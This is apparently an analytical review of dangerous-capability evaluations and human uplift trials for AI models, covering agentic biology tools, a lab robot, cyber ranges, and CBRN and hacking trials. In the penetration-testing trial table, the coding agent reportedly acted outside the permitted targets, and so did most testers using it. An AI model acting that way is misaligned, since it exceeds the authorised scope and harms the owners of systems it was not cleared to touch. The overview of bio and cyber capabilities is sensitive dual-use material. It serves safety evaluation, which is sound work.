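The drop is weaker evidence than it seems of Ryle's gap between having a maxim and applying it, because the researchers wrote the two sets of questions separately. The questions about goals aren't the earlier questions with context added, so they may simply be harder. A fair comparison would include both kinds of question about each tool.

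### Running the tool

Choosing a tool doesn't show that an agent can operate it, so Lee and colleagues also had the agents run two tools. EVEscape predicts which mutations would help a virus avoid antibodies, and ESM3 designs proteins. Both have important legitimate uses in vaccine design and protein engineering, but an earlier risk index had rated them high priorities for attention.

In the EVEscape task, the agent received the program's code and the paper that introduced it, with the tables of results removed. It had to find and run the right code, regenerate the missing numbers and add up those that applied to a particular virus protein. An answer counted only if it was within 0.01 of the correct total. Many of the models that attempted it succeeded in most of their ten attempts. When they failed, it was often because of one mistake in otherwise sensible work, and Lee and colleagues think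 a diligent human helper could have caught many of these mistakes.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were probably among the strongest models in the study, but refusals and filters stopped most of their attempts, so the results are least informative about the models that might have done best.

The agents had to use ESM3 to redesign a protein so that it differed from the original by more than a set amount. Lee and colleagues used a harmless fluorescent protein and an influenza protein. They checked whether the agent used the right functions and whether the output had a few basic properties, such as a suitable length. They did not test whether the new proteins worked.

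A useless protein can easily pass these checks. Lee and colleagues examined three redesigned fluorescent proteins that had passed every check and closely resembled the original in shape. Of the 17 amino acids they considered essential to the protein's function, only two survived in all three designs. The task shows that an agent can operate the software, which is all Lee and colleagues intended.

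Lee and colleagues wrote several versions of each prompt, with increasing amounts of biological information, to imitate users with different levels of expertise. The extra information didn't reliably help with EVEscape, and on the influenza protein the agents did worse as the prompts became more detailed. Similarly, more maxims don't help Ryle's weak chess player, because a lack of maxims isn't his problem. But facts helped when they addressed the agents' actual difficulty. Giving the agents the correct length of the fluorescent protein eliminated one of their main errors, and when the prompt listed the essential building blocks, nearly all the successful attempts kept them.

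Agents have almost certainly improved at this kind of work. Lee and colleagues cite a test in OpenAI's report on its o1 model that involved a task with AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The best model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the others never did. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the 2026 agents were fairly successful at operating unfamiliar research software.

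### ABC-Bench and the laboratory robot

*ABC-Bench* goes further than RAND's study in one respect, because its developers tried one of its tasks in a real laboratory. It has three tasks. In the first, the agent designs DNA fragments that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join together. In the second, it writes a program for a liquid-handling robot to join DNA fragments. The third concerns a safeguard against the misuse of synthetic DNA. Software checks the agent's work against fixed criteria and gives partial credit, so a score of 90% doesn't mean nine out of ten attempts fully succeeded.

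The developers ran eight models ten times on each task and left out the samples that a model refused. An asterisk marks scores where the model refused at least half of the samples.

| | Fragment design | Robot program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%* | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 73% |
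| Claude Opus 4 | 71%* | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70%* | 100% |
| Human experts (average) | 33% | 20% |

The models did worst on the task about safeguards, and several refused it entirely. The developers attribute the poor performance to the task's need for a new idea, since the other two tasks rely on well-documented methods. They conclude that models apply established methods at an expert level but are weaker at solving novel problems.

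The experts were biologists with a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. *ABC-Bench* reports that every model beat the median expert on every task it tested, but on fragment design the median expert scored about zero. This follows from the experts' 33% average and the paper's ranking of each model among the 12 experts who did that task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score but outranked only 11 experts, so one expert must have had a perfect score too. Kimi K2.5 outranked seven with 75%, and Qwen3.5 outranked 11 with 76%, so four experts scored about 75%. Those five experts account for practically all of the average, so the other seven scored about zero.

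Part of the reason is that the test made biologists write code. The developers acknowledge that an expert would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand, and they found programming errors in several submissions. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that the task about safeguards may be the better comparison, because people were most competitive there. On fragment design, the more informative comparison is with the five experts whose designs were mostly or fully right. Four models scored above 90%, better than four of those five experts, and the other models did about as well as those four experts.

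For the laboratory trial, the developers used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, one of the leading models in June 2025. A human assistant gave it the instructions from a commercial DNA assembly kit, webcam photographs of the robot and a description of where the materials were. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the program. When the program wouldn't run, the assistant passed on the error message, and the model consistently fixed the fault in one try. The developers confirmed by sequencing that all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

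The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. In simulation, it had software for checking its program but didn't always use it thoroughly, whereas in the laboratory it received every error message until the program ran. This illustrates the objection to Ryle, because the model didn't know the robot's commands well enough to get them right at first, but feedback made up for it. The robot also did the pipetting, so somatic knowledge mattered much less than it would have for a person at the bench.

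Three successes are few, and a method that works only 40% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 6% of the time. The job was also routine, using a kit and the manufacturer's own test DNA, and a person set everything up. An agent can complete most of the overall benchmark by writing code, and SecureBio stresses that many obstacles to making a dangerous pathogen lie outside the three tasks.

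SecureBio tested both what GPT-5.5 knows and what it can do. On four static tests, the model almost always beat the experts. On *ABC-Bench*, it did well but set no records, and although its biological reasoning was strong, it sometimes made simple mistakes such as wrong indentation in a program. On ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which agents use biological AI tools to design proteins, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little. Some of its refusals still contained part of a correct answer, so scoring every refusal as zero would slightly underestimate what the model provided.

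### Knowledge and action in cybersecurity

Older models show a wide gap between what they know about hacking and what they can do. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes CTFKnow, a set of 1,996 multiple-choice questions and as many open ones, drawn from more than 700 hacking competitions. GPT-4o answered 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but did much worse on the open ones. It solved 19.5% of actual competition challenges.

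GPT-4o solved 36.5% of the challenges when it could look up relevant material while it worked, nearly twice as many as without the lookup, but it still failed to solve most of them. Ryle thought that a weak player would often fail to recall the right maxim when he needed it, and the lookup addresses that weakness.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) tests both knowledge of cybersecurity and the ability to apply it. Leading models scored about 70% on knowledge, 20% to 40% on multi-step contests of attack and defense, and 22% on attacks against robots. A security vendor produced the benchmark, and the vendor's own model scored highest on one of the knowledge tests. However, the gap between knowledge and practical performance appears across models and is consistent with other results, including a similar gap that Meta found in four open models. SpaceXAI's figures for Grok 4.6 are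 a more recent comparison.

| Source | Model | Knowledge questions | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* | GPT-4o | 88% | 20%, or 37% with lookup |
| Meta | Four open models from 2025 | 61–71% | 18–28% of Cybench, none of ten practice machines |
| *CAIBench* | Leading models of 2025 | About 70% | 20–40% for attack and defence, 22% for robots |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 90% | 80% on CyberGym |

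The difference between two percentages is a poor measure of the gap because it depends on how hard each test is. Harder questions would shrink the difference without any change in the model. The difference also depends on scoring, because a question tests one piece of knowledge, whereas a hacking challenge usually gives no credit until every step has succeeded. If a challenge had 13 steps and a model got each one right 88% of the time, it would complete only about 19% of such challenges (0.88^13), close to GPT-4o's actual result. Real steps aren't independent and an agent can retry, but the example shows that a wide gap could come from a small error rate at each step.

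The same arithmetic helps explain why agentic scores can rise so quickly. If the model's success rate on each step rose from 88% to 98%, the share of challenges it completed would quadruple to 77%, while its score on a knowledge test would rise by ten points.

Scores on long attacks have also risen sharply. On AISI's cyber ranges, GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps of a 32-step attack on average, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved even the hardest range. Knowledge scores had far less room to rise because GPT-4o already answered most knowledge questions correctly.

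For the strongest models, the gap between knowing and doing has narrowed greatly, and on some public ranges it has closed. Testers can no longer assume that a model with expert knowledge of hacking will be unable to apply it, though this may still be true of small or older models. A range requires only the techniques on the route an agent takes, so even a perfect result doesn't show whether the model can carry out the many other techniques it could answer questions about.

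### What a failed agentic test shows

An agent that completes a task has shown that it can do so with the tools it had, but when an agent fails, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or unclear instructions. Grok 4.3 failed many attempts at RAND's ESM3 task because it found no graphics processor on the machine and concluded that the software couldn't run, although its instructions said that the CPU was sufficient. Lee and colleagues counted these attempts as failures, which is fair for a test of agents working alone, but they thought a brief correction from a user would probably have fixed the problem.

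The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *CAIBench* found that the agent set-up changed results by a factor of up to 2.6, and AISI's agents also got further when they could process more text. A tester with a basic set-up and a small budget could therefore report that a model is harmless when a well-funded attacker could use it to cause harm.

Meta's tests of hacking skill show how hard it is to rule this out. Meta limited attempts to 15 minutes because successful ones usually finished well before then and more time added almost nothing. That is good reason to think time didn't constrain those agents, but agents with better tools, such as a way to keep notes or look things up, might have made good use of more time.

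The number of attempts also matters. Meta gave a model credit for a challenge if any of ten attempts succeeded, so a model with a 7% chance per attempt would pass about half the time. The pass rate over ten attempts is more relevant when an attacker can easily keep trying, as with a program that runs on the attacker's own computer, while the success rate per attempt is more relevant when a failure uses up materials or alerts the victim.

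Evaluators have begun to measure these effects directly. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), British, EU and Australian evaluators ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 tasks. They changed one setting at a time to estimate how much each affected the success rate. A model's failure is much better evidence of inability if testers have done this and found that better tools, more attempts and a larger budget no longer help.

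## What people can do with a model's help

A model that can't complete a task alone may still help a person complete it. Trials measure this help, called uplift, by comparing the results of people who have the model with those of people who don't, and the model's own score can't replace either group's results.

A model's score when tested alone may be a poor guide to how well people do with its help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

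The result of a trial also depends on its design. If the control group has no internet access, part of the model's measured benefit comes from facts that anyone could have looked up. If there is no control group, as in Reflection AI's trial of Beam, nobody can calculate uplift. Participants' skill matters because experts may succeed without help and complete beginners may fail even with it. Time matters similarly because both groups may fail a hard task in an hour, and the control group may catch up if given a month.

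Early trials found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet in planning biological threats. In a RAND exercise, plans made with and without a model did not differ significantly in viability.

### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

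*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study that Scale AI and SecureBio published in February 2026, found much more. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program in Python. Each typically did one long coding task, either with models or without.

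The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 was added midway. In the control condition, participants could search the internet without AI summaries. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. The accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. The effect varied a great deal between tests:

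| Test | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Fragment design, from *ABC-Bench* | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Everyone who attempted Long-Form Virology (the last row) received the scientific paper that the task was based on, so participants without models already had the most useful source. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the lack of uplift. But they accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

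Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, the novices beat the experts' average of 22.2%. The comparison may favour the novices, however, because they had what Zhang and colleagues call "ample time", while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, though, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from this exam online, which weakens the comparison.

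The finding of large uplift is fairly convincing because it appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exact size of the uplift is less certain, since only ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions. Participants were also overconfident. When novices with models said they were completely certain, their average score was only about 45%. Such a novice would have trouble knowing which parts of a plan to trust.

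### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial in a real laboratory, run by the research organisation Active Site between June and August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials.

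Half the participants could use only the internet. The others could also use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block hazardous answers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available late in the trial.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models gave no measurable advantage in completing all three.

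There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference just missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended regularly. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Active Site tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people passed through one stage after another.

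Active Site then pooled the tasks in an analysis it chose after seeing the data. It estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore plausibly be anything from a 26% reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

The result surprised people who had followed the benchmarks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

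### Why the two trials differ

The version of the models explains little of the difference, because both trials relied on much the same models from mid-2025.

Chance may explain part of the difference. Active Site had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Low statistical power probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the two studies' intervals barely overlap. Zhang and colleagues' 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 when converted from an odds ratio to a ratio of success rates, using a baseline of 5% accuracy. The laboratory interval ends at 2.62. This comparison is rough, since the tasks and statistical methods differ.

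Physical skill, a form of tacit knowledge, is the most obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques that text conveys poorly. The results for individual tasks don't fit the explanation well. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling, yet more than half the control group managed it, and models helped most clearly with it. The group with models did slightly worse than the control group only at assembling DNA, which begins with a problem that people can solve on a computer.

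Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined that problem for SecureBio and RAND. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and a suitable method before joining the fragments in the laboratory. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so most appeared to have failed in the laboratory work.

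But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. More people went wrong before the physical work (31) than during it (17), and the conversation records show that the models often gave incorrect advice. The 41% may overstate how often the full group would have succeeded after choosing correctly, since the people who did choose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

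The type of task therefore matters, but in more ways than whether it is digital or physical. Zhang and colleagues' novices did very well on a DNA design task with models, while many of Active Site's novices failed at a DNA problem that was also digital. One possible reason is that Zhang's novices could program, which would have helped them get a model to analyse sequences and check the results. The laboratory tasks were also long, so one bad early choice could ruin later work that was otherwise sound.

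On this evidence, the laboratory trial doesn't show that lack of physical skill will keep uplift low. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poor prompts better. They think a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but only a trial with people can confirm it.

Such trials can't keep up with new models. One of the trial's two senior authors writes in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The post recommends running large trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. It also warns that a trial may underestimate a model, because people need time to learn to use it and others may later build tools around it. In the laboratory trial,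 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine.

Other laboratory evidence is mixed or thin. AISI tested non-experts on writing protocols for recreating a virus and checked in a laboratory whether the protocols were feasible. Non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol as those using the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. How worrying this is depends on the starting rate, since a fivefold increase from 1% would be much less worrying than one from 15%. AISI also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried a standard procedure with bacteria, using either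 an AI reasoning model or only the internet. The pilot had at most ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Creating plans and improving them

Trials are hard to compare because they differ in participants, control groups and scoring. In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, including some who had worked on the Bacterial Biothreat Schema, proposed a common approach for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) requires testers to decide before a trial who counts as a non-expert, which kinds of attack are in scope, and how large a difference counts as *material uplift*.

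A trial of the framework tested an unnamed model before its release, with 527 participants. In three of the four domains, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course, but people with a degree in the subject were excluded. Participants wrote plans for invented scenarios, and nobody carried them out. The experts who scored the plans didn't know which ones had been written with the model's help.

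Participants were in one of three groups. The first planned with the internet only and then revised their plans with the model on a second day. The second used the internet only and stopped after one day. The third used the model from the start and also stopped after one day. This design separates two kinds of uplift:

- *Generative uplift* is the model's help in creating a plan. It compares the third group with everyone who planned without the model on the first day.
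- *Revisionist uplift* is the model's help in improving an existing plan. It compares the first group's plans before and after revision.

The measure of revisionist uplift lacks a comparison with people who revised their plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from a second day of work.

Gupta and colleagues also separate technical help from operational help. Technical experts judged the science, such as whether the steps were accurate and complete, while operational experts judged practical matters, such as the chance of avoiding the authorities. Uplift counted as material only if at least one measure showed a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of its scale, for both creating and revising plans.

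| Domain | Plans made with the model | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological ratings for expert-level instruction are almost the same, yet only the radiological domain showed material uplift. The ratings measure the model's capability without comparing its help to anything else. Expert-level instruction adds little if participants can find equally useful information online.

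The results also varied by the kind of help. In at least one domain, the changes for creating plans and for revising them were both statistically significant but in opposite directions, so a trial of only one could have been misleading. In the chemical domain, the model gave no technical uplift, but its operational help with revising plans came close to the threshold. The radiological result came mainly from technical help in creating plans.

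This divergence is a problem for the framework's rule, which counts uplift as material only when a model helps with both creating and revising. If these are different abilities, a model could help greatly with one and still show no material uplift. The rule guards well against false alarms but could miss a real danger. A developer could reduce that risk by publishing both results for every measure and treating a large gain in either as a reason for further testing.

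The scores are also experts' guesses about untested plans, which is unavoidable in this field. Gupta and colleagues report that the company added safeguards after the radiological result and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again.

### Trials with hackers

Cybersecurity trials can use practice networks, so testers can observe whether an attack works. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, but none were expert hackers. Half could use AI, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

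Most differences in completion rates for whole attacks were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by 5. Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough skill or motivation to carry on. Half the participants with AI met refusals, whereas in the digital biology study 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

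The cyber results became dated within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, compares AI agents with people. It concludes that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. When an agent can do most of the hacking itself, a trial of how well novices use a chatbot's advice may miss the main risk.

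A trial from November 2026 did find large uplift among people who already had relevant experience. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They paired testers with similar experience and gave everyone eight hours on the same practice network. One tester in each pair could use Claude Code, a coding agent, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could use no language model.

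| | With the model | Without | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, although someone working without it got the highest score, 158. The agent alone scored higher than the average person with the model but never got into the internal network. Its score is a rough guide because it comes from a single run. A person and the model together got further than either usually did alone, and testing the model by itself would not have shown this.

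Yu and colleagues also report that the group with the model found 104 distinct weaknesses and the group without it found 62, with 46 found by both. The model therefore widened the range of weaknesses people found, but the group without it found 16 that the other group missed, including 11 in the two most serious categories. One reason may be that people using the same model tended to take similar approaches.

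This trial may have found so much more uplift than RAND's because its participants were more skilled and its model was newer. The scoring may also have mattered, since participants earned points for each weakness, whereas RAND's main result depended on finishing a whole attack.

### Capability and risk

Even a trial that shows large uplift doesn't show how likely an attack is. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that cybersecurity researchers too often treat a model's success on a task as direct evidence of risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A capability test identifies a hazard and provides some information about its frequency, but little about the damage.

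How often attackers use a capability also depends on whether they want it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, needs little expertise or helps them avoid defences. The damage depends on who adopts AI, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables people who couldn't attack before.

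Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and language models can write convincing messages cheaply. Another group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the messages was probably not what limited attackers. Some scammers may prefer clumsy messages, because only the most gullible people reply to them. A benchmark that rewards fluent writing would then be a poor measure of how much a model helps attackers.

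The reasoning is sound, but the evidence on adoption is old. Phishing reported in 2023 is weak evidence of what attackers do with agents in 2026, and Anthropic has since found hundreds of accounts using Claude for malicious cyber activity. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves acknowledged that adoption might be gradual.

Their own test also has gaps. They wrote 100 realistic questions that an attacker might ask an assistant and labelled them with ATT&CK techniques. None of the questions concerned Resource Development, the tactic that includes writing malicious software, which was the most common use in Anthropic's sample. In their table, they also divide the number of questions under each tactic by its number of techniques, but this ratio doesn't measure coverage because several questions can concern the same technique.

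The best reply to Lukošiūtė and Swanda is that attackers' interest in using a model for a task adds little risk if the model can't help with it. A convincing low score on a capability test can therefore rule out a hazard without any data on adoption. Developers can also test capability before release, when they can still add safeguards, whereas evidence of adoption comes only after people have started to misuse the model. In biology, where large attacks are extremely rare, waiting for such evidence could mean waiting until a disaster has happened.

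Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept part of this reply, since they call benchmark performance the first component of estimating frequency. The disagreement is mainly about what a high score justifies. A high score is a good reason to run a trial with people and to investigate who would use the capability and what damage they could do, but it can't settle those questions.
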